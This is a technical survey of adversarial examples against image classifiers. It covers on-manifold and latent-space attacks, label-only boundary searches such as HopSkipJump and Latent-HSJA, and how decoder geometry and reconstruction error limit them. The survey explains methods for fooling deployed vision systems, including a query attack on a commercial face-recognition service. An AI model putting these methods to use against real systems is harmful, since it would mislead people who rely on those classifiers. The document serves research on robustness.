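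Stutz and colleagues attribute this to training, which brings the loss close to zero on natural images. If the loss is constant along M near x, its gradient at x has no component tangent to M, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave M.

The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears, because a random direction would give nearly the same angle. In a 28×28 image, which has 784 pixel values, a random perturbation has about √(50/784), or 25%, of its length inside a 50-dimensional subspace, and its distance from that subspace is 97% of its length. For the six transformation numbers of FONTS, the distance is 99.6%. The projection test shows that ordinary perturbations leave the manifold, but it cannot easily distinguish a gradient that systematically points off the manifold from one whose direction is unrelated to it.

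Bordt and colleagues made a finer comparison by measuring the share of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space, ‖g_T‖₂/‖g‖₂, where g_T is the gradient's projection onto that space. For a random vector, this share would be about √(k/n), where k is the dimension of the tangent space and n is the dimension of the image space. The gradient's average share was significantly higher than that on all six of their datasets, which included CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images. This rules out the simplest version of the argument about the loss, in which a classifier's output changes only off the manifold. It doesn't strictly contradict the argument itself, because they used the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and that logit can vary along the manifold while the loss stays near zero.

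### Searching along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold itself. They encoded each image as z = enc(x) and searched for a change ζ to the code:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

The search over codes is PGD with the decoder placed in front of the classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇ₓL, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Each column of J describes how the image changes as one coordinate of the code changes. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of ∇ₓL that is orthogonal to all these columns, so the search cannot follow it.

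On FONTS, the researchers could use the true decoder. For the other datasets, they trained VAE-GANs, which are VAEs with a GAN's discriminator added. Each code had ten numbers, and the limit η was 0.3. The attack produced changes a person can name, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. On CelebA, the generator's quality limited the results.

On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The search has ten directions instead of 784, and the training images vary along those ten, so the classifier has already learned to handle many such changes. The successful changes also usually altered pixel values more. Removing the tail of an 8 turns some bright pixels black, an ℓ∞ change close to 1, more than any ordinary perturbation limit allows.

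Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) later encountered the same conflict between natural changes and the ℓ∞ norm in *OMG-ATTACK*. They trained one network to produce perturbations and a discriminator to recognise the altered images. Under an ℓ∞ limit, training did not converge because the discriminator could always tell which images were altered. They switched to an ℓ1 limit, which caps the average change and lets the attack concentrate the changes in a few regions.

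### Why on-manifold examples resemble ordinary mistakes

An on-manifold example is an image that could have appeared in the dataset. Stutz and colleagues therefore call such examples generalisation errors, the mistakes that a test set measures. To check this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed. The link between test error and the latent attack's success rate was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate.

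Test error and vulnerability to the latent attack are related but not equal, because test error is an average over randomly drawn images, whereas the attack searches for the worst image near each one. A network with a test error of 1% could still be vulnerable near most of its test images if its rare errors were spread widely enough.

If on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. It improved accuracy substantially on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) covers larger problems, where training on latent attacks raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9%. The benefit seems to depend on how well the generator matches the data.

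### The cost in a linear model

A linear classifier makes it possible to calculate how much confinement lengthens the shortest successful change. Suppose the label depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, and that f(x) is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most efficient perturbation points directly against w, and it reaches the decision boundary at length

f(x)/‖w‖₂

Now confine δ to a k-dimensional subspace V. Split w into its projection w_V onto V and a remainder. The remainder is at right angles to every δ in V, so it cannot affect the score. The shortest successful change becomes

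f(x)/‖w_V‖₂

To find the typical size of w_V, choose n perpendicular axes so that the first k span V. The squares of w's coordinates along these axes add up to ‖w‖₂². If w points in a random direction, no axis is special, so each squared coordinate is ‖w‖₂²/n on average. The first k of them add up to

average of ‖w_V‖₂² = (k/n) · ‖w‖₂²

The subspace keeps a fraction k/n of the gradient's squared length, or about √(k/n) of its length, so the shortest successful ℓ2 change grows by a factor of about √(n/k). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this relation for random subspaces in *Robustness of classifiers* and showed that individual cases stay close to it once k reaches a few hundred.

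| Search space | k | n | n/k | Growth in the shortest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 512 numbers, 224×224 image | 512 | 150,528 | 294 | about 17 times |
| Stable Diffusion code, 256×256 image | 4,096 | 196,608 | 48 | about 7 times |

GANs commonly use a code of 512 numbers. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model whose autoencoder turns a 256×256 image into a 32×32 grid with four numbers in each cell. The unrestricted attack on ResNet-50 by Guo, Frank and Weinberger typically changed each pixel value by 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. A change 7 times as large would be about 9, and one 17 times as large would be about 22.

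Fawzi and colleagues also tested the relation on real networks, using 1,000 images for each. When they confined the search to a random hundredth of the dimensions, the formula predicted a tenfold increase. The measured average was 10.4-fold for VGG-19 on ImageNet and 11-fold for a small network on CIFAR-10.

The same relation applies to attacks with a fixed budget. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD in random subspaces on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Under an ℓ2 limit, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(k/n), so confining the search to 1/48 of the dimensions had the same effect as dividing the budget by 7. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it depended on ε·k/n, which shrinks much faster as k falls, but success fell markedly only when the attack could vary fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. Both generators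 in the table are well below that level. However, the ℓ∞ experiments let the attack change only a random selection of pixel values, while a generator spreads its changes over the whole picture, so the ℓ∞ result may not apply to generators.

### Curved boundaries and gradients that are not random

The calculation assumes a flat decision boundary, but a confined search has to travel further, which gives the boundary more room to bend towards the image or away from it. Fawzi and colleagues measure this bending by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it. Their proof for curved boundaries requires the radius to be at least about 5n/k times the shortest unconfined change, which is more than 1,400 times for the 512-number code. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two-dimensional slices through real networks' boundaries looked nearly flat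 except where boundaries with different classes met.

A generator's images also form a curved surface, so the approximation G(z) + Jζ becomes less accurate over a long latent step, and the search gains or loses directions as it moves. The factors of 7 and 17 are therefore best read as estimates for short steps.

The assumption that the gradient is random matters more. If a share α of the gradient's length lies in the allowed subspace, the shortest change grows by a factor of 1/α, whatever the values of k and n. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) analyze different subspaces in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, α is zero, and in a locally linear model no change inside it brings the image closer to the boundary. A few dimensions can be enough if the subspace contains the directions that gradients most often share across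 images.

The share that Bordt and colleagues measured is this α. Since it exceeded √(k/n) on every dataset, confining the search to those manifolds should enlarge the required change less than the formula predicts. The low-frequency attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger shows how large the difference can be. With 1/64 of the dimensions, a random subspace would require a change 8 times as large as an unrestricted search would, but theirs was only 1.6 times as large. Neither search is certain to find the smallest change, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Generators also make smooth, coordinated changes, so a good ImageNet generator may require a change well below 17 times as large.

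With adversarial training, confining the search should lengthen the shortest adversarial change by even less. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, a model is less sensitive off the manifold than on it exactly when its gradient lies mostly in the tangent space. They found this pattern in networks trained to resist attacks. Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised α on all their tasks. If half of the gradient's squared length lay in the tangent space, confinement would lengthen the shortest change by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. The smoother perturbations that succeed against adversarially trained networks fit this explanation.

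### Keeping the true label

A small pixel budget roughly ensures that an image still shows the same thing, but a limit on changes to the code z does not. The decoder may turn a small change in z into a large change in the image, and a generator trained on every digit can pass smoothly from a 5 to a 6. If the image becomes a 6 and the classifier labels it "6", the classifier is right and the attack has failed.

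Stutz and colleagues therefore define a valid on-manifold adversarial example by the true distribution of images and labels, p. The altered image x′ must satisfy both conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y, and p(y|x′) > p(y′|x′) for every other label y′

For an image x′ to be adversarial, the classifier must mislabel it, and the original label must still be the most probable one. This definition makes sense only for images that have some probability of occurring. Far from the manifold, p(y|x′) is undefined, and the true label of a noisy picture depends on what people see in it.

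Some definitions are looser. Bar Tal and colleagues define each class's manifold as the set of images that a perfect classifier would assign to that class. They require only that the altered image lie in any of these sets, so a 5 that has turned into a convincing 6 still qualifies.

Since nobody has access to p, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, however far the search moves through its codes. When they used one generator for all classes, the alterations changed the true label of some EMNIST digits, even after they cut η from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these examples slightly lowered accuracy because some were mislabeled. Xiao and colleagues use conditional generators, which take the class as an extra input, for the same purpose.

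Class-specific generators reduce the problem but do not remove it. They make x′ plausible as a picture of class y (p(x′|y) is not too small), but the definition requires y to be more probable than every other class. Some people write 5s that look like 6s, and a generator trained on 5s can learn to draw them. An attack that searches for mistakes is likely to find these ambiguous pictures, since classifiers often get them wrong. The method also needs enough labelled images of each class to train a good generator, which is much easier for ten digits than for 1,000 kinds of object.

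### Is leaving the manifold the cause of adversarial examples?

According to the off-manifold account, adversarial examples exist because networks learn to behave well only on the manifold M and fail on images outside it. This is a stronger claim than the observation that ordinary perturbations move images off M. On-manifold adversarial examples are a problem for the account, because a network that behaved well everywhere on M would have none.

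Xiao and colleagues compared PGD in pixel space with PGD on the codes of conditional generators. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after each attack.

| Dataset and training | After pixel-space PGD | After latent-space PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel-space attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% |
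| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, trained on pixel-space attacks | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, trained on latent attacks | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, so the two exploit largely different weaknesses. The pixel attacks had budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, while the latent attacks had limits only on their codes and could change the image much more. Larger changes can more than make up for having fewer directions to search, so the table does not show that a latent search is more efficient.

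For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave attacks along two groups of directions the same ℓ2 budget. They computed the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. They used the directions with the most variation as a stand-in for the manifold and those with the least as a stand-in for off-manifold directions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 12% under an attack confined to the top 500 of the 3,072 directions, 22% under one confined to the bottom 500, and 5% under unrestricted PGD.

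This counts against the idea that networks fail mainly in directions where natural images do not vary. Still, the top 500 eigenvectors are a crude model of the manifold. They span a flat space, and most points in it are smooth blotches of colour that don't look like photographs, so an attack can stay in that space and still leave the true manifold. Xiao and colleagues also claim that the top directions work better against an adversarially trained network, but they quote the accuracies, 58.7% and 66.4%, in an order that contradicts the claim.

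Their theoretical model offers a reason why adversarial training protects so poorly against latent attacks. They assume that the data follow normal distributions with no variation in some directions. Any step in those directions raises the loss without limit, whereas a step along the manifold raises it by a finite amount. Ordinary attacks therefore step off the manifold, and adversarial training rarely includes steps along it. However, the loss in this model measures how improbable an image is, while an ordinary classifier's loss does not automatically penalize improbable images.

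*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on vision-language models push images off the manifold of clean embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes from its inputs. This supports the off-manifold account inside the model but does not directly test it in pixel space. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that attacks fail to transfer between networks because they drift off the data manifold. Its remedy includes resizing images or reducing the number of colour levels during the attack. These operations also suppress fine-grained noise, so better transfer could come from smoother perturbations alone.

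*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the off-manifold account cannot fully explain adversarial examples, citing the on-manifold examples of Stutz, Hein and Schiele. It instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of what it calls machine perceptual manifolds, roughly the sets of inputs a network treats as the same concept. If such a set extends in far more directions than the natural images of that concept do, it will contain many pictures that people would label differently. The theory implies off-manifold examples and also allows for on-manifold ones.

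## How attacks search a latent space

An attacker who has the classifier's gradient can run PGD on the latent code, as Stutz and colleagues did with their VAE-GANs. For attackers who have no gradient, or no particular photograph to alter, methods introduced between 2017 and 2022 sample around an encoded photograph, generate an image from scratch, or search using only the classifier's labels.

### Sampling around an encoded photograph

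Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, first trained a GAN on unlabelled images. They then trained an inverter, I, a network that takes an image and outputs a code. Its training minimises the sum of two losses:

average of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ over real images x, plus λ times the average of ‖z − I(G(z))‖ over random codes z

For images they set λ to 1. The first loss makes the decoded copy resemble the photograph. The second keeps the inverter's output close to the bell-curve distribution on which the generator was trained. Without this second loss, the inverter could assign a photograph a code far from any the generator saw in training, and a small step from that code might decode to nonsense.

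The attack looks for the code z̃ closest to I(x) for which f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. It searches in widening rings:

1. Draw 5,000 random codes whose distance from I(x) is between r and r + 0.01, starting with r = 0.
2. Decode each code and submit the image to the classifier.
3. If any image gets a new label, return the one with the closest code. Otherwise, increase r by 0.01 and repeat.

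This search needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even on a random forest, which is built from decision trees and has no gradient. But it takes many queries. Against LeNet, a small convolutional network, the average successful code was a distance of 1.61 from the starting code, I(x). Reaching that distance takes about 160 rings, or 800,000 queries for one handwritten digit. A faster version starts with a large ball around I(x) and shrinks it whenever it finds a successful code closer to I(x). Zhao and colleagues found it about four times as fast.

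On MNIST, with codes of 64 numbers, a person could describe the changes. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The researchers also compared LeNet (98.7% test accuracy) with a random forest (90.5%). Over 100 test images, the average distance was 1.61 for LeNet and 1.24 for the forest, and fooling LeNet took the larger change for 78% of the images. Accuracy and distance also rose together across 80 neural networks. This agrees with the later finding of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold examples behave like ordinary test errors.

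The second image experiment used 64×64 photographs of churches and towers and codes of 128 numbers. The attack changed the label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. This is weaker evidence, because the new label may be correct for a picture that has gained a tower, and the classifier was right only 71.3% of the time before any attack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small changes to the code preserve the true class, and that large changes sometimes alter it.

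The search condition has another weakness, because it compares the new label with the photograph's label, f(x), rather than with the label of its decoded copy, G(I(x)). If the inverter's error alone changes the copy's label, the search succeeds in the first ring. The researchers found that adjusting the inverter's code for each image improved the results.

### Generating an image from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without a source photograph. Their generator takes a random code z and a class y, and draws an image G(z, y) of that class. An auxiliary classifier, c, learns alongside it to recognise the classes. The attacker picks a true class, y_source, and a wrong label, y_target, and then adjusts z to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

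L₀ = −log f(y_target | G(z, y_source))

L₁ = (1/k) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y_source | G(z, y_source))

L₀ is small when the target classifier f gives the wrong label a high probability. L₁ is zero when every number in the code stays within ε of its value in the random starting code z⁰. Without L₁, the search might end at the same picture every time. L₂ is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended class. The method is white-box, since it uses the gradient of f.

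The auxiliary classifier's agreement does not guarantee that people will find an image realistic, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out. Song and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the images. Five workers judged each image, and a majority vote decided its label. Workers could also say that an image belonged to no class.

The first targets were two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the classifier's label for certain images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the proofs capped the success rate of any pixel-space attack at 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The new attack reportedly succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first and 88.8% against the second. The proofs still hold, because they cover only images close to a real one.

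The researchers collected 1,000 images per digit that already fooled the classifier, and these rates are the share in which workers saw the intended digit. The rates therefore leave out searches that found nothing. Workers accepted only 48% and 57% of the images meant to be 1s, compared with 80% to 97% for every other digit.

The second set of targets had undergone adversarial training.

| Target | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of PGD | Success of generated images | The same, with pixel noise |
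|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA faces, male or female | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the PGD column directly with the others. PGD could make only small pixel changes but could aim for any wrong label, while their own attack had no limit on pixel changes but had to produce a chosen label. The table still shows that training on small perturbations gives little protection against newly generated adversarial images.

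For the last column, the attack also optimised a small amount of noise added to every pixel, up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. With this noise, the search can move in all n directions, which the generator alone does not allow. The noise made no consistent difference against the network under attack, but it helped the images fool other networks. MNIST images made against the adversarially trained network caused error rates on five other classifiers of 5% to 23% without the noise and 15% to 37% with it.

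An attack that doesn't start from a source image has no reconstruction error, because there is no original for the result to differ from. However, the attacker can choose only the image's class, not the particular image. This is enough to manufacture a new stop sign that a car will misread, an example Song and colleagues give, but the method can't be used to alter a particular photograph.

A successor, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), adds a loss term that trains the generator to produce images the target classifier mislabels. The attacker can then generate adversarial images from ordinary random codes, without a separate search for each one. Many newer attacks use diffusion models instead of GANs.

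### Finding the boundary from labels alone

Ring sampling wastes queries because a failed sample tells the attacker nothing about where to look next. HopSkipJump, the work of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses failures as well as successes to estimate which way the decision boundary faces. Like the Boundary Attack, it works in pixel space and starts from an image that already has a wrong label. It then repeats these steps:

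1. Bisect the line between the current image and the original until the current image lies just on the wrong-label side of the boundary. By the paper's stopping rule, this takes about 26 queries for a 224×224 image.
2. Estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. To do this, take B small random steps δu₁ to δu_B from the current image x and query the classifier after each one. Let φ be +1 if the image still has the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b.
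3. Move the image along the estimated normal, away from the boundary. If the wrong label is lost, halve the step and try again.

The average in step 2 points into the wrong-label region because it adds the random steps that land in the region and subtracts those that land outside it. Moving along the normal before bisecting again lets the attack reach the boundary at a point closer to the original. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so most of the queries are used to estimate the normal.

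Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the method converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest point on the boundary has this property, but more distant points can have it too.

One comparison of HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack used 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table shows the median ℓ2 distances converted to a typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

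| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 54.5 | 25.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 7.2 |

HopSkipJump was much better at every stage, but a targeted attack still left an easily visible change of about 25 steps after 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, it had not converged after 25,000 queries.

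Later hard-label attacks built on this method. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), QEBA and PSBA keep its framework but estimate the boundary's normal in smaller spaces. The Triangle Attack, by contrast, neither estimates a gradient nor stays on the boundary. CGBA searches along a semicircle, which works better on curved boundaries.

Newer attacks don't always produce better images. Khine and colleagues compared several untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. After 1,000 queries, CGBA's images had an average SSIM of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the older HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump scored higher, with 0.94 to CGBA's 0.89. Against a vision transformer, CGBA scored higher throughout.

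### HopSkipJump in StyleGAN2's latent space

In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) ran the same steps on codes instead of pixels. Their method, Latent-HSJA, uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that can generate detailed faces. Each code has 18 lists of 512 numbers, 9,216 in all. A ready-made encoder produces a code w_src for the source photograph and a code w_trg for a photograph of the person the classifier should predict instead.

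The search starts at w_trg and moves towards w_src. It bisects between codes, takes random steps in code space, and decodes every candidate before submitting it to the classifier. It tries to minimise the distance ‖w_adv − w_src‖ while the classifier still gives G(w_adv) the target label. Every image in this search is a face produced by the generator, whereas early pixel-space results show the target photograph mixed with noise.

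The main test used a ResNet-18 that recognised 307 celebrities with 87.8% accuracy. Na and colleagues report LPIPS and a face-similarity score, for which higher is better.

| Queries | Similarity, HopSkipJump | Similarity, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, HopSkipJump | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
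| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search was ahead up to 5,000 queries but then nearly stopped improving, and the pixel search had overtaken it on both measures by 20,000 queries. A test on a classifier of male and female faces gave a similar pattern, except that the two methods were almost equal on LPIPS at the end.

The comparison favours Latent-HSJA in two ways. First, its scores compare the attacked face with G(w_src), the decoded copy of the source, so the encoder's errors don't count against it. HopSkipJump's scores use the photograph itself. Second, the researchers used only faces whose decoded copies kept the photograph's label. The reported success rate of 100% follows from the method, which starts with the target label and keeps it throughout, so the measure that matters is how close the result comes to the source.

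With Clarifai's permission, they also attacked the company's commercial service, which recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each gave an average similarity of 0.694 and an LPIPS of 0.125, both worse than on their own classifier. At the price they quote, $0.001 per query, each image cost about $20.

An attacker may not need a photograph of the target. When the researchers submitted 80,000 random faces from a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the classifier assigned at least one face to each of the 307 people. Any of these faces could serve as a starting point. The researchers also suggest a hybrid attack that begins in latent space and finishes with a pixel-space method, which would suit the pattern in the table.

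### What a search gains and loses with fewer dimensions

Fewer dimensions make each query more informative. *QEBA* (2020) gives a formula for the accuracy of HopSkipJump's estimate. With B queries in n dimensions, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals is

c · √(B/n)

where c is between 0.64 and 1. A cosine of 1 is a perfect estimate, and 0 means that the estimate is at right angles to the truth. For 100 queries on a 224×224 image, the result is about 0.02.

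If the search runs over a code of k numbers, k replaces n. Latent-HSJA's code has 9,216 numbers, so after 100 queries the cosine between the estimated and true normals in code space is about 0.08. A pixel search would need about 16 times as many queries to estimate its own normal as accurately. This difference probably explains much of the latent search's early lead, although the latent search also benefits from starting with a clean face.

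An accurate direction in code space may still be a poor direction in image space. Let α again be the share of the pixel gradient's length that lies in the allowed directions. If an attacker draws the random steps from a k-dimensional subspace of image space, the expected cosine with the full gradient is

c · α · √(B/k)

For a random subspace, α is about √(k/n), and the formula gives c · √(B/n), as it does for a search over all the pixels. Reducing the dimension therefore helps only if the subspace contains more of the gradient than a random one would. QEBA uses subspaces such as low-frequency patterns for this reason, which raises the cosine for 100 queries to about 0.06.

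QEBA restricts only the random steps that estimate the normal and keeps the image itself in pixel space, while Latent-HSJA restricts the image too. However many queries Latent-HSJA makes, it can get no closer to the source than the nearest image its generator can produce that has the target label. Khine and colleagues argue that often none of the images a generator can produce within a small distance of the photograph are adversarial. *Subspace Attack* (2019) raises the same concern about searches restricted to the directions spanned by gradients from other networks. Adversarial examples may lie far from those directions, so such attacks could often fail.

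A targeted latent search begins with a valid image, so the problem appears as a change that stops shrinking. Latent-HSJA's results level off, which fits this account, but the levelling off could also come from a search that settled at a poor point on the boundary, or from measuring distance in the code instead of the image.

### Why equal latent steps change the image unequally

Distance in a code is an unreliable guide to distance between images. For a small change ζ to the code, the image changes by about Jζ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives introduced earlier. Its length is given by

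‖Jζ‖₂² = ζᵀJᵀJζ

The matrix JᵀJ has k perpendicular eigenvectors, v₁ to v_k, which are directions in the code. A step of length s along vᵢ changes the image by about sσᵢ, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value of J. If σ₁ is 100 times σ₂, a step along v₁ changes the image about 100 times as much as an equal step along v₂. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number, and a decoder with a high condition number is called ill-conditioned.

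Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured this unevenness in several GANs, using LPIPS instead of pixel differences. The eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values, spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the effects of equal steps could differ by a factor of about 300 to 100,000. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, the strongest directions turned an animal's head or changed its size, while the weakest made subtle changes to individual pixels. When people were shown changes along the ten weakest directions, only 48.5% saw any difference, compared with 93.5% for the ten strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times smaller.

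Random sampling hides how much the effect of a latent step depends on its direction. A random direction mixes all k eigenvectors, and the few strong ones account for most of the change, so random steps of equal length alter the image by similar amounts. All the codes in one of Zhao and colleagues' rings can therefore seem to change the image equally, although particular codes in that ring could decode to images nearly identical to the original or very different from it.

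The effect does not average out when an attack searches for the shortest change to the code. Suppose a decoder has two directions, with σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 1. The classifier's score must fall by 30, and each unit of image change lowers it by 1 in the first direction and by 3 in the second.

| What the attack minimises | Code change (v₁, v₂) | Length in the code | Length in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
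| Distance in the code | (2.75, 0.83) | 2.9 | 27.5 |
| Distance in the image | (0.3, 9.0) | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The shortest code change alters the image almost three times as much as necessary. It relies on the first direction because a small step there changes the image a lot, even though the classifier is more sensitive to the second direction. This may be why Na and colleagues sometimes got an unusable image from a code very close to the source's.

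One remedy is to measure a step by ‖Jζ‖₂ instead of ‖ζ‖₂, or to take smaller steps along the strong directions. Wang and Ponce found that the strong directions were largely the same throughout a GAN's latent space, so an attacker could measure them once and reuse them for every image. Scaling the steps this way improved a gradient-free search in BigGAN, and in another generator it let them cut the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without a worse result. They were looking for images that strongly activate units inside a network, not adversarial examples, but the search problem is similar.

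Small singular values also limit gradient-based attacks. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇ₓL, so its component along vᵢ is multiplied by σᵢ. If σᵢ is close to zero, the attack barely moves in that direction, even when the classifier is very sensitive to the resulting image change.

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, studied a related problem in attacks that alter an autoencoder's input to spoil its reconstruction. They found near-zero singular values in many layers of NVAE, a deep VAE, but only mildly uneven ones in a simpler β-VAE. They then changed the attack's objective to combine distortion at the output with distortion in the layers before it, so that a weak gradient from one layer would not stall the search. This made little difference on the β-VAE but increased the damage on NVAE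 by 38% to 57%, which shows that an autoencoder can appear robust only because the attack's gradient was too weak.

The result does not apply directly to searches for a code that fools a classifier. Ramanaik and colleagues measured separate layers, not the Jacobian of a whole decoder, and their attacks also pass through the encoder. In DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion-based decoder, the severe ill-conditioning was in the encoder's last layer. A search that starts from an existing code and uses only the decoder would avoid that layer.

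## How reconstruction error limits fidelity

An attack on a particular photograph x₀ usually starts from the code that an encoder gives it, E(x₀). The image decoded from this code already differs from the photograph. If the search ends at a code z and the attacker uses the decoded image G(z), the total change is the sum of two parts:

G(z) − x₀ = [G(E(x₀)) − x₀] + [G(z) − G(E(x₀))]

The reconstruction error, G(E(x₀)) − x₀, exists before the attack begins, and the search adds the rest. If r is the reconstruction error and s is the change made by the search, the squared length of the total is

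‖r + s‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² + ‖s‖₂² + 2 r·s

The term r·s is negative if the search repairs some of the reconstruction error. Most attacks are unlikely to do this, because they search for images that fool the classifier, not for the details that the decoder lost. If r and s are roughly at right angles, r·s is close to zero, and the squared length of the total error is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. For example, if r has length 22 and s has length 10, the total has length 24.2, and halving s reduces it only to 22.6. A better search therefore improves fidelity only slightly once the reconstruction error is the larger part.

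### Range error and inversion error

Let z* be the code whose decoded image is closest to the photograph. The reconstruction error then splits again:

G(E(x₀)) − x₀ = [G(z*) − x₀] + [G(E(x₀)) − G(z*)]

The range error, G(z*) − x₀, arises because the decoder cannot reproduce the photograph x₀ exactly. Every image the decoder can produce, attacked or not, is at least this far from x₀, so the range error strictly limits fidelity. The inversion error, G(E(x₀)) − G(z*), arises because the encoder does not produce the best code, z*. An attacker can reduce this error by adjusting the code without changing the decoder.

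At z*, no small change to the code brings the image closer to the photograph, so the range error is at right angles to every direction in which a small latent step can move the image. A short search from z* cannot cancel any of this error, and the squared lengths add as in the example above.

Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, call the range error "representation error". They trace it to codes of the wrong size, GANs that skip parts of the training data, and training data that leave things out. In one example, a GAN trained on celebrity portraits reconstructs a man without his glasses and beard. They instead use invertible networks, in which the code has as many numbers as the image and every image has exactly one code. These networks have no range error, but even television static has a code, so the decoder alone no longer prevents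 an attack from producing noise.

*Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) describes a way to tell the two errors apart. The researchers first used gradient descent to recover images that the generator had produced from random codes, so an exact match was known to exist. The recovery was almost perfect. They then ran the same search on real test images and found an average squared error per pixel of 0.005 for handwritten digits and 0.020 for faces. Since the search had worked on generated images, they attributed the remaining error to range error. This assumes that the search works equally well on real images, which may be optimistic. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) also found that range error was the largest part of the total.

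Inversion error can be substantial too. *ResetEdit* (2026) works with pictures that Stable Diffusion itself generated, so the range error is zero. Encoding such a picture still does not return the code it came from, so the method has to optimise the code afterwards.

Iyatomi (2026), in *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement*, measured the problem on six image collections. For each test image, Iyatomi started with the encoder's code and optimised it to reduce the squared error. The resulting improvement is the recoverable gap. One correction method closed an average of 40.7% of this gap and raised PSNR by 1.74 dB, which is about a third less squared error. By a rough calculation, closing the whole gap would remove about four-fifths of the squared error, so most of the error in these autoencoders came from the encoder's choice of code.

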